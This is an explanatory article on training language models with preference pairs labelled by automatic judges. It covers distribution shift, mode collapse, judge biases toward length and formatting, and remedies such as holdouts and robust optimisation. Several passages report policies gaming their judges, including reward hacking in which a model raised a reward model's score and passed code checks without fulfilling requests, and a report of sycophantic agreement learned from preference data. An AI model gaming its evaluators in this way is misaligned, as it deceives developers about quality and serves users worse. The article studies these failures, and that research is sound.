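# Distribution shift and mode collapse in training on preference data from automatic judges

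## Preference data and the judges that label it

A language model first learns to predict text and then, usually, to imitate written examples of good answers. In a further stage, called preference training, the developer takes pairs of answers to the same request, with the better answer in each pair marked, and adjusts the model to give answers like the better ones more often. People used to mark the pairs, but this is now often done by an automatic judge, which may be another language model, a network that predicts preferences, a checklist or a piece of test code. One judge may label hundreds of thousands of pairs, so its preferences can affect the finished model more than any single human labeller's. Models trained this way may do worse on users' requests than on the requests they trained on, and their answers may become more alike.

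### One pair, from prompt to update

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" The model being trained, called the policy, writes two answers by sampling. It picks each next word at random according to its own probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt give different answers. One answer is a short paragraph that says to harden the wax with ice, scrape it off, and iron out the rest through paper. The other gives the same advice as a list with bold headings. The judge marks the list as better. The prompt, the two answers and the mark form a preference pair.

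Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, divides this work into generating candidate answers, evaluating them, and converting the evaluations into something a training algorithm can use. Song argues that the choices made in these steps determine what a model learns more than the algorithm does. The tablecloth pair makes that plausible because it doesn't include the reason for the verdict. If lists win often enough, training will make lists more probable, regardless of why they won.

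The usual mathematical account of such verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters. A reward model is a network that learns these scores from preference pairs. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, write its training loss as

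L = −E[log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))],

where x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer, y₋ the other one, and E the average over the dataset. A pair that the network ranks correctly with a lead of 1 adds 0.31 to the loss. The same pair ranked wrongly by the same margin adds 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the order in the labels.

The reward model can then score answers that no judge has seen, and the policy can train to raise its score. Developers do not usually let it chase the score freely. They maximise

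E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref is the reference policy, typically a frozen copy of the model as it stood when this stage began. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. At β = 0.1, making an answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy costs 0.23 points of reward. At β = 0.5 it costs 1.15. A small β therefore lets the policy move further.

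Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has a known exact solution, which relates an answer's reward to the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. DPO uses this ratio as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training is then close to ordinary classification, because for each pair it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy.

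Basic DPO is offline because it learns from a fixed set of pairs. In online training, the current policy generates new answers throughout training and the judge scores them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common online algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

### How the kinds of judge reach a label

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade answers. It can score each answer, with the higher score winning, or compare two answers and choose the better one. In a comparison, the choice can depend on which answer comes first, so careful developers ask twice and swap the order. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, did this for 382 pairs. The two verdicts agreed on 307 pairs (about 80%), and the experiment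 used only those for DPO training and testing.

A reward model scores each answer without needing instructions, and the answer with the higher score wins. A generative reward model falls between a reward model and an LLM judge. It is a language model that developers have trained or tuned on preference data, and it writes its verdict as text, sometimes after reasoning.

A rubric grader checks an answer against a list of requirements, typically using a language model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a demanding version used for the open-weight model Beam. Some prompts had about 22 requirements each, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every required item and 0 otherwise. A code check relies only on what a program can measure, such as whether code passes its tests or how many words an answer contains, and an answer that passes ranks above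 one that fails. Reflection added a language-model judge to its code checks for instruction following because, with the code checks alone, the policy learned to pass them without fulfilling the request.

### From human labels to machine labels

Early work on learning from human feedback, such as the 2020 summarisation research by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, used only human preference labels. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises answers using written principles, and a language model supplies preference labels. The broader practice became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee and colleagues later simplified RLAIF by using an off-the-shelf language model to label preferences.

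UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui and colleagues released in 2023, gave developers a convenient format, with four answers to each prompt and quality scores for each answer. To turn it into pairs, Shen and colleagues took the best and worst answer to each prompt and kept the pair only if their scores differed by at least 1.5 points. Many developers now use a variation of this method.

The change happened mostly to save money and time. Lambert says in *Lecture 7*, a course lecture on synthetic data, that machine-made data lowered the price of a post-training experiment and was much faster to collect, though it only worked once models of about GPT-4's ability were available. Consistency was another reason. Song notes that human raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits any reward learned from their ratings.

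The drawbacks of switching to automatic judges are harder to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and machine labels as the reverse. Averaging many labels reduces noise but not bias. If five people each mislabel 30% of pairs independently, their majority vote is wrong on only about 16%. But if a judge marks the tablecloth list as better because it is a list, asking it five times returns the same mistake five times, and a model trained on more of its labels learns the mistake more reliably.

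Shen and colleagues call LLM labels noisier than human ones, which seems to contradict this. The difference is mostly in vocabulary, because they count every departure from the true label as noise, including systematic errors. Still, "low noise" is relative. A judge that changes its choice on a fifth of pairs when the order of the responses changes is hardly consistent, and human labelers share some tastes too.

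### Labelling practice in 2025 and 2026

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese research group LLM-jp, gives the most fully documented recent example of the UltraFeedback recipe. The group drew prompts mainly from its earlier training data and sampled four answers to each from the model itself. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, provided that the best score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. Safety prompts had their own five-point scale and looser thresholds. To keep the model from just learning to write more, the group dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. That left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, which the group then trained with DPO at β = 0.5.

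The same model, gpt-oss-120b, also wrote most of the example answers for the preceding stage of training and filtered them for quality. Its preferences therefore influenced the writing, filtering and judging of the data, and a length filter in the last step can remove only a little of that influence.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows that preference pairs can be built without a judge. For the reasoning version of the model, the developers took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model does better. Training Olmo to imitate the larger model's answers had made it worse, but pairing those answers with poor ones gave it a useful training signal.

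This approach goes back to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which compared the size rule with a judge by having GPT-4o relabel the same pairs. Models trained on the two sets of labels were comparable in quality, except on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that also uses an LLM judge. The judge may therefore add little when the two responses in a pair clearly differ in quality.

Olmo 3's developers combined both methods for its ordinary chat version. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), they used 125,000 pairs from the size rule, 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The paper also reports that this stage more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with the user. Training on the size-rule pairs alone produced more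 of it than the GPT-judged pairs alone. Evidently, preference data made without a judge still contains unwanted preferences, since the stronger model's answers carry its habits as well as its competence.

Reflection's method for open-ended conversation is more elaborate and still involves people. A generative reward model compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer (the anchor) from another model on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. It returns one of five verdicts, which Reflection maps to a reward between 0 and 1. Scoring each answer separately worked less well because the scores bunched into about a quarter of the range. Reflection also subtracts a length penalty to offset the reward model's bias toward long answers.

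Every two weeks, five human annotators rate each pair of answers from the latest versions of the model on 200 to 300 prompts. Reflection uses these ratings to recalibrate both the reward model and a separate judge that it keeps for evaluation.

In the first attempt at this, the model's rating in Reflection's internal comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the judge's score without raising the quality that the score was meant to measure. A second version, with stronger judges and anchors, levelled off too soon, and only the third kept improving. For the final model, the evaluation judge predicted a 56.5% win rate against a rival, GLM-5.2, and human raters gave 56.3%. This is good evidence that the judge tracks average human preference on such prompts. It is weak evidence about variety, because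 a win rate is based on comparing answers one prompt at a time and need not fall if every winning answer has the same layout.

### Distribution shift, mode collapse and homogenisation

Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts, answers or judgements in training and those in deployment. For example, a model might train on pairs of answers to one-line factual questions, while its users paste in forty-page contracts and ask for revisions over six turns.

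Training changes the policy that generates the answers, so the answers can shift even if the prompts stay the same. LLM-jp's pairs came from the model's own samples, all drawn before DPO began. Judgements also shift. When Reflection's raters compared early, weak versions of Beam, their preferences depended most on how well an answer covered the question. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more, so a judge fitted to the early ratings would have kept rewarding thoroughness after people had begun to want concision.

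A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set therefore doesn't reliably predict its value in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that on static tests, reward models that reason before their verdict beat those that answer immediately, but that the order usually reversed when a policy trained against them. The study measured this with a learned model, not human raters. A reward can hold up during training, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked one over 25,600 answers per run, all produced by the policy as it changed. The average gap between the reward's stated confidence and the policy's actual accuracy was 0.074, about half that of a more conventional judge, and the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. Over-scoring is easy to detect in these tasks because they have an answer key, which conversation lacks.

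Mode collapse occurs when repeated samples from a single prompt concentrate on a few kinds of answer, though other good ones exist. For example, a model asked a hundred times to name a bakery might answer "The Golden Crust" eighty times. Homogenisation occurs when outputs converge across prompts or across models, as when a condolence note, a recipe and a bug report all have bold headings and bullet points. One can occur without the other, since a model may propose a hundred different bakery names but present them all in the same format.

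Distribution shift and mode collapse make each other worse. If the judge overrates a kind of answer that was rare in its calibration data, the policy produces more of that kind and less of everything else. Its answers become less varied and move further from what the judge was tuned on, which makes the next round of scores less reliable. Song describes how DPO and similar methods can quickly reduce the variety of what a policy writes, which leaves little to compare in the next set of candidates.

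The filters in current pipelines can make it harder for a policy to recover from mode collapse. Under a rule like LLM-jp's, four near-identical answers with near-identical scores yield no preference pair. The Olmo 3 developers likewise discard any group of answers with identical rewards, because it carries no training signal. The prompts on which a policy has already collapsed are therefore the most likely to drop out of its training.

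## How judge-labelled pairs differ from the tasks users bring

A developer who builds preference pairs chooses the prompts, the models that answer them, and the judge that picks the better answer. Users bring their own requests, read answers from the finished model, and judge them by what they needed. The training data can therefore differ from real use in its prompts, its answers, and its judgments, and reducing one of these differences can leave the others unchanged or even increase them.

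### Three distributions and three gaps

Song describes a preference dataset as the result of three draws: a prompt from some distribution of tasks, candidate answers given the prompt, and a preference signal given both. For pairs, the probability of a training example is

P_train(x, y, y′, ℓ) = p_train(x) · μ(y, y′ | x) · J(ℓ | x, y, y′),

where x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, ℓ is the label, μ is the process that supplied the answers, and J is the judge. Deployment has the same structure with different factors:

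P_use(x, y, y′, ℓ) = p_use(x) · π(y, y′ | x) · H(ℓ | x, y, y′).

Here π is the trained policy, and H is the choice a user would make if they saw both answers. Users rarely see two answers, so H is mostly unobserved.

Prompt shift is a difference between p_train and p_use. It occurs when a dataset is full of exam questions and machine-written instructions but users mostly want help with their own documents. Answer shift is a difference between μ and π. It was present from the start in the pairs that Olmo 3's developers took from two Qwen models, and it arises in pairs sampled from the policy itself once training changes the policy. Judgement shift is a difference between J and H on the same two answers, as when the judge picks the thorough answer but the user wanted the short one.

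The rate at which a judge agrees with users is an average over prompts and answers, so it depends on the mix of both. Suppose a judge agrees with users on 90% of short factual questions and 60% of open-ended requests. If the training set is 90% factual and 10% open-ended, overall agreement is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. If users' requests are 40% factual and 60% open-ended, the same judge's overall agreement is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%.

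The errors also shift from factual questions to open-ended requests. The judge mislabels 13 of every 100 pairs in the training mix, and 9 of those concern factual questions. In the users' mix it would mislabel 28, including 24 open-ended requests. The training set contains very little useful information about open-ended requests, although they make up most of the use. Only 100 of every 1,000 pairs are open-ended, and the judge labels 60 of them correctly and 40 incorrectly, a surplus of just 20 correct labels.

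Answer shift can have the same effect while the prompts stay fixed. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 choose between answers it had earlier scored equally. Its choices matched the reference labels 66% of the time when the two answers were close in quality and 94% when they were far apart. Suppose, again with invented proportions, that 70% of training pairs are far apart and 30% are close. Agreement would be 86%. If the policy then improved until only 20% of its own pairs were far apart, agreement would fall to 72%.

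### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

Developers often validate a judge with a single figure, such as the correlation between its scores and reference scores. Landesberg tested how well that figure predicts the judge's ability to choose among answers to one prompt, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models of broadly similar quality. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data.

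The overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered it to 0.27. Landesberg also measured recovery, the share of the possible gain that a judge achieves. Choosing at random counts as 0% and always choosing the best answer counts as 100%. GPT-5 reached 21%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

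The two correlations differ because scores vary mostly between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and both the judge scores and the reference scores are low for all of those answers. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. These shares imply that agreement on how answers to the same prompt rank contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation, and agreement on which prompts get better or worse answers contributes the other 0.41.

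Preference training cannot use the 0.41. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b), and both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so anything that shifts both scores equally cancels. Landesberg tested selection with a fixed judge and did not train a policy, so the size of the effect in training remains unmeasured.

Coarse scoring accounts for part of the weakness. GPT-5 used only about 20 values on its 100-point scale and gave equal scores to two-thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare the two answers directly in 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones, which make both methods look better.

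However, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four answers and the answer with the best record won. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12% of the possible gain this way, against 26% when it scored the answers separately. GPT-5 recovered 69%, against 80%. These tests were small, with 100 and 40 prompts, but they show that a developer should test the labelling format on the task at hand.

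The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added one deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling the four similar answers apart. A developer who checks a judge on pairs like Olmo 3's, which match a large model's answer with a very small model's, would get a similarly inflated result.

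A stronger judge helps. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, Llama-3.3-70B had a within-prompt correlation of 0.23 and recovered 19% of the gain, Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.42 and recovered 48%, and GPT-5.2 had 0.70 and recovered 69%. For all five judges tested, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation. All these figures use reference scores that came with the dataset, not fresh votes from users, so a judge whose preferences match the reference scores would look better here than it would against users' votes.

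### Where judges and people part, by type of task

Landesberg repeated the exercise on other datasets, which gives a rough picture of how a judge's usefulness depends on the task.

| Dataset | Answers per prompt | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Share of possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena prompts, similar models | 4 | 0.27 | 67% | 21% |
| Mathematics, marked right or wrong | 4 | 0.30 | 37% | 32% |
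| HelpSteer2, rated chat answers | 2 | 0.62 | 32% | 50% |
| RewardBench 2, a test for reward models | 4 | 0.63 | 19% | 87% |

Judging recovers 87% of the gain on RewardBench 2 but 21% on Arena prompts, roughly a fourfold difference. The table cannot isolate the effect of the task, because the datasets differ in their candidate answers and reference labels as well as their prompts. The difference is still a reason not to assume that a benchmark score will hold for chat.

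In the mathematics row, the judge recovered less than a third of the gain, even though these problems have definite answers. The judge in the invented example above did well on such questions. An LLM judge has to notice the error in a derivation, which may be as hard as solving the problem. The fact that a task can be checked in principle is therefore weak evidence that an LLM judge will be accurate on it.

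Expert work is even harder for models to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart while reporting strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60% agreement only at its highest effort setting and scored 48% at its lowest. The weakest model agreed about 41% of the time.

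With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the pairs overlap because one proposal can appear in up to ten of them. The ranking of models on TASTE is therefore weak evidence of which models are better. The evidence that models do worse than researchers is stronger, because nearly every model Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range expected from guessing.

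Some of the errors arose because the models dwelt on how well a proposal answered the research question, which the instructions had told both researchers and models not to do. On pairs written for the same question, 42% of the models' explanations were based mainly on fit to the question, against 5% for pairs from different questions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. This is a simple form of judgement shift, because the models gave weight to something the researchers had set aside. Swapping the order of the proposals also moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

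A judge's agreement can also hold steady on one kind of task while falling on another. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that changing a judge's rubric can leave its benchmark accuracy intact while shifting its preferences on other tasks.

People also disagree about which option is better, and sometimes call a tie. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs in which two domain experts and two crowdworkers labelled each pair. About 26% of the labels were ties. In TASTE, researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time before discussion. Reading mistakes explained 17% of the disagreements, different expectations about what would work 23%, and different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility 21%. A judge can reasonably aim to avoid the reading mistakes, but no single label can be right for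 everyone when people weigh the criteria differently.

In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train the judge to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. The training loss combines the KL divergence from those shares with an ordinary loss on the majority label. Suppose three of five annotators prefer answer A. A judge that gives A a probability of 99% and one that gives it 60% both match the majority, but the first has a KL divergence of about 1.2 from the human split and the second has a divergence of zero.

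Five annotators are a small sample, so Chen and colleagues also search for the least favourable split within a set distance of the observed one and train the judge on that. They report that on sentence comparisons, summary ratings and chat preferences, their method matched human splits better than training on majority labels, which treats a 60–40 split as a certainty. A judge trained their way could mark a preference pair as contested, and the developer could give that pair less weight.

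### Relabelling fresh answers from the current policy

The direct remedy for answer shift is to replace μ with π by sampling new answers from the current policy, having the judge label them, training on the labels, and repeating. Online methods do this continuously, and some versions of DPO do it in rounds. Song describes a trade-off between the two sources of answers. A fixed set of answers from strong models is stable and easy to reproduce, but it trains the policy on text it would seldom write. Fresh samples match the policy but take more compute to generate, and a weak policy can supply poor answers whose errors build up over successive rounds.

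Another method takes less compute: it keeps the old answers and changes their weights. Song lists several variants, which multiply an example's weight by something like π(y|x)/μ(y|x), the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the source. An answer that is a tenth as likely under the current policy as under the source then counts a tenth as much. This reduces the influence of answers that the policy has become less likely to give, but it doesn't add the answers that the policy has since begun to produce.

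Fresh answers also make the judge's task harder. Four samples from one model tend to resemble each other more than answers from four models do, and Landesberg's results show that judges are weakest on similar answers. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores, but the judge recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain and picked the best answer 27.4% of the time. The same judge had recovered 44% on answers from several policies. The pilot was small and used a different reference, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable, but its direction is consistent with the other results.

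Relabelling can therefore reduce answer shift but increase judgement shift. This is a bad trade if the judge's errors on near-identical answers are consistently biased, for example towards longer or more heavily formatted text, because each round of relabelling repeats the bias and online training can amplify it.

Scoring answers repeatedly recovers a little of the lost signal. On 500 of the Arena prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores per answer. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. An adaptive version, which rescored only the top two answers and only when they were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 judge calls per prompt, compared with 20 for full rescoring.

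Keeping the judge up to date may have helped Reflection with Beam, but Reflection changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much relabelling contributed.

### Prompts from real use and a human-labelled holdout

Drawing the prompts from real use brings p_train closer to p_use. In the invented example, the share of factual questions in the training set would fall from 90% to 40%, and measured agreement between the judge and users would fall from 87% to 72%. A developer who selected datasets by judge agreement would therefore reject the new dataset, even though it better matches the work the model will do.

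Of 1,000 pairs, 600 would now be open-ended, with 360 correct labels and 240 incorrect ones. The surplus of correct labels on open-ended requests rises from 20 to 120. Training can average out the judge's errors and use that surplus if the errors don't consistently favour one kind of answer. But if all 240 do, the policy has six times as many examples of the judge's bias to learn from. Real prompts therefore help more when the judge is accurate on them, or at least inconsistent in its mistakes.

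A developer can find out which case applies by holding out a set of real prompts with human-labelled answers that never enter training. The mix of tasks in this holdout affects how precisely it measures agreement on open-ended tasks. If 300 holdout pairs follow the 90/10 training mix, only 30 are open-ended, and an observed agreement of 60% on those 30 could reflect a true rate from about 42% to 78%. If the same number of pairs follow the users' mix, 180 are open-ended and the range narrows to about 53% to 67%.

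The holdout does not need to be very large, because the judge's scores on unlabelled prompts can make the estimate more precise. Landesberg used doubly robust estimation, in which a model predicts the result for every prompt from the judge's scores, and the errors on the labelled prompts are used to correct the average prediction. With reference labels for all 5,000 prompts, the estimate of recovery was 21.0%. With labels for a random tenth of them, it was 23.2%, with a 95% interval from 17.3% to 29.1%, which is precise enough to reveal a weak judge.

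Landesberg also tried labelling more of the prompts on which the judge's top two scores were close, but this gave a less precise estimate than labelling prompts chosen at random. The variance was 20% higher with a quarter of the labels and twice as high with half of them. The prompts with close scores were not the ones with the most uncertain outcomes.

Each pair also needs labels from several people, because some of the apparent disagreement between judge and users may be disagreement among users, and the developer can't separate the two with one label per pair. If 60% of users would prefer A, one randomly chosen person will favour B 40% of the time, and a majority of a randomly chosen panel of five will favour B about 32% of the time.

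Rescaling the judge's scores will not fix a problem that a holdout has exposed. Landesberg calibrated the scores of five judges towards the reference without changing their order. The overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed. Preserving the order keeps the same winner in every preference pair, except where the calibration creates ties. Adding answer length to the calibration broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points, but agreement on which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points. To improve the labels, a developer has to retrain or replace the judge, change its instructions, or get better labels elsewhere.

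A holdout also goes out of date. Beam's raters changed their priorities as the model improved, and a fixed holdout of old answers would not have shown that change.

### Sending selected pairs to people

People could also label part of the training data itself, preferably the pairs where their labels make the most difference. Miranda and colleagues proposed this in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), for which they built MultiPref. They trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be after training on a given mix of human and machine labels, and used the predictions to decide which pairs people should label. The approach depends on those predictions being accurate.

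Landesberg's routing tests show why this is difficult. The obvious rule, asking for a better label whenever the judge's top two scores are close, did barely better than choosing prompts at random. When a quarter of the prompts could get better labels, random choice gave an average answer quality of 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the closeness rule gave 0.796. Choosing with perfect knowledge of where better labels would help gave 0.834.

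The rule fails because the value of a better label is the probability that the judge is wrong multiplied by the harm the mistake does. When the judge's scores were far apart, it was wrong slightly less often, but its mistakes did more harm, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The top two scores were also almost always equal, so the gap between them gave little information.

Asking the judge for an interval worked better. In a test on 500 prompts, GPT-5 gave each answer a score and a 95% interval, and Landesberg got better labels for the prompts with the widest intervals. At the same budget, average quality was 0.808, compared with 0.798 when prompts were chosen at random and 0.836 when they were chosen perfectly, so this method achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. The intervals were too narrow (only 74% contained the reference score), but their relative widths were still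 about as informative as the spread of five repeated scores.

These results are also relevant to filters like LLM-jp's, which keep a pair only if the judge's scores are far apart. If a wide score gap between the top two answers barely predicts a correct choice, the filter may remove fewer labelling errors than it seems to. The finding doesn't apply directly, because LLM-jp compares the best answer with the worst, which should be easier to tell apart.

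Landesberg's tests used the better label as the reference, so it was right by definition, but a real person's label can be wrong. On TASTE's proposals, a single researcher's first opinion agreed with another's about half the time, so buying one such label for a difficult pair would add almost nothing. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had discussed and then held with strong confidence. It stayed between 42% and 59% in every other group, so discussion without the confidence filter was not enough. Requiring a two-point difference in scores raised agreement to 83%, but cut the number of same-question pairs from 58 to 18.

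Labels of this quality take a lot of time. Researchers spent 90 minutes reading and scoring the proposals for five questions, and another 60 minutes discussing them. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that this allowed roughly ten minutes per proposal and doubted that it was enough to form a considered opinion. If the commenter is right, reliable human labels for expert tasks take even more time than *TASTE* suggests. Human labels are probably a better use of effort on everyday requests, where the labeller can easily put themselves in the user's place.

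### Distributionally robust optimisation

The remedies so far change the data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) leaves the data alone and changes the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the dataset. DRO minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a certain KL divergence of the dataset, in the hope that the users' distribution is among them. In practice this amounts to minimising

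λ log E[exp(L(z)/λ)],

where L(z) is the loss on example z and λ controls the emphasis on difficult examples. Take two examples with losses of 0.5 and 2. Ordinary training gives each of them half the weight. With λ = 1, the second gets 82% of the weight, and with λ = 4 it gets 59%.

The extra weight is useful if the second example represents a kind of request that is underrepresented in the dataset. If its loss is high because the judge chose the wrong answer, DRO makes the policy learn the judge's mistake faster. Judge-labelled data contain both kinds of example, and the loss alone is not enough to tell them apart.

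Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, add a second weight to deal with this. They train small classifiers to estimate how likely an answer is to come from a trusted distribution, such as answers that people preferred. They use these estimates to give each example a factor h(z), and the loss becomes λ log E[exp(h(z)L(z)/λ)]. In the example above, suppose the second pair looks unlike the trusted answers and gets a factor of 0.2, while the first gets 1. With λ = 1, the second pair's share of the update falls from 82% to about 15%.

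Tests of the method, called DoRA, used Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training data imitated a mixed dataset by adding two machine-written answers to each prompt in human preference data on dialogue and summarisation. DoRA was combined with three existing training losses, and GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers with the preferred answers in the data. DoRA raised the win rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by one to four points. The largest gain was on dialogue with Mistral-7B and the LIRE loss, where the win rate rose from 72.8% to 84.0%.

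Tests of each weight separately show that using only one can give worse results than using neither. On the same dialogue task, DRO alone cut LIRE's win rate from 72.8% to 65.0%, which fits the worry about mislabelled examples, while the classifier weights alone raised it to 80.8%. On summarisation with another loss, RRHF, the baseline win rate was 70.0%. It fell to 52.8% with DRO alone and to 48.3% with the classifier weights alone, but rose to 72.0% with both.

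The results were weaker on UltraFeedback, the closest of the three datasets to current practice. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, LIRE rose from 28.7% to 31.3%, RRHF hardly changed, and a version of DPO for ranked lists fell from 18.8% to 18.3%. On a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, no score changed by more than 0.3 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers performed worse because UltraFeedback's preferred answers come from many different models and so do not form a single recognisable target.

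A more basic difficulty is that DoRA needs a trusted source to define the target. In the dialogue and summarisation data, people had chosen the preferred answers. Where an automatic judge has chosen them, the classifiers learn to recognise the kind of answer the judge tends to choose, and DoRA gives more weight to examples of that kind. A modest set of human-labelled answers to real prompts could supply a better target, but would require some of the human work that automatic labelling was meant to save. DoRA also corrects only the mixture of answers to a given prompt, not how often each kind of prompt appears, so the shortage of open-ended requests in the invented example would remain.

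## What judges reward besides quality

The answers an automatic judge chooses are often longer than those it rejects, with more bold text and lists. Some judges also favour text they generated themselves. People like length and structure too, so these preferences are not always mistakes. They cause problems when they are much stronger than users' preferences or when they outweigh the content of an answer.

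### The paired-edit test

If answers with lists win often, the judge may favour lists, or the models that write lists may write better answers. A paired-edit test separates these explanations by changing a single feature. The tester takes an answer with a list, removes only the list formatting, and has the judge choose between the two versions. A judge indifferent to list formatting picks each version half the time, with a tie counting as half a win for each.

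*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) ran this test with 200 pairs for each feature, made from small open models' answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading judge at the time, preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with a list 75.75%, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with links 87.25%.

The figure for lists should be 71%, counting each tie as half a win. In the paper's own breakdown, GPT-4 Turbo called 53% of the list pairs a tie, chose the list in 44.5% and chose the plain version in 2.5%. The preference for lists is not in doubt, because when GPT-4 Turbo did pick a winner, it picked the list about 95% of the time.

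The same test on three reward models gave a more varied picture:

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX after debiasing) | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| ArmoRM (reward model that scores several attributes) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |

A judge with no preference could favour a feature in about 43% to 57% of 200 pairs by chance. ArmoRM's results for lists and emojis fall in that range, but all the others show a real preference for or against the feature. All four judges favoured bold text, but their preferences on emojis differed, with FsfairX and OffsetBias usually choosing against them.

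OffsetBias also shows that correcting some biases can leave others unchanged or make them worse. It fine-tuned FsfairX on data designed to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias, and the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Human and GPT-4 labels compared

Zhang and colleagues also counted features of the answers in existing preference datasets. In about 50,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people voted, the preferred answers averaged 192 words, 20% more than the 160-word average of the others. In about 170,000 pairs from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 chose, the preferred answers averaged 325 words, 36% more than the 239-word average of the others. Both people and GPT-4 favoured bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, GPT-4 usually more strongly. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

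These counts can't isolate the effect of the labeller, because the two datasets contain different prompts and answers. AlpacaEval compares answers from 258 models with GPT-4's. If the better models in that pool also wrote longer answers, even a judge that rewarded only quality would seem to favour longer answers.

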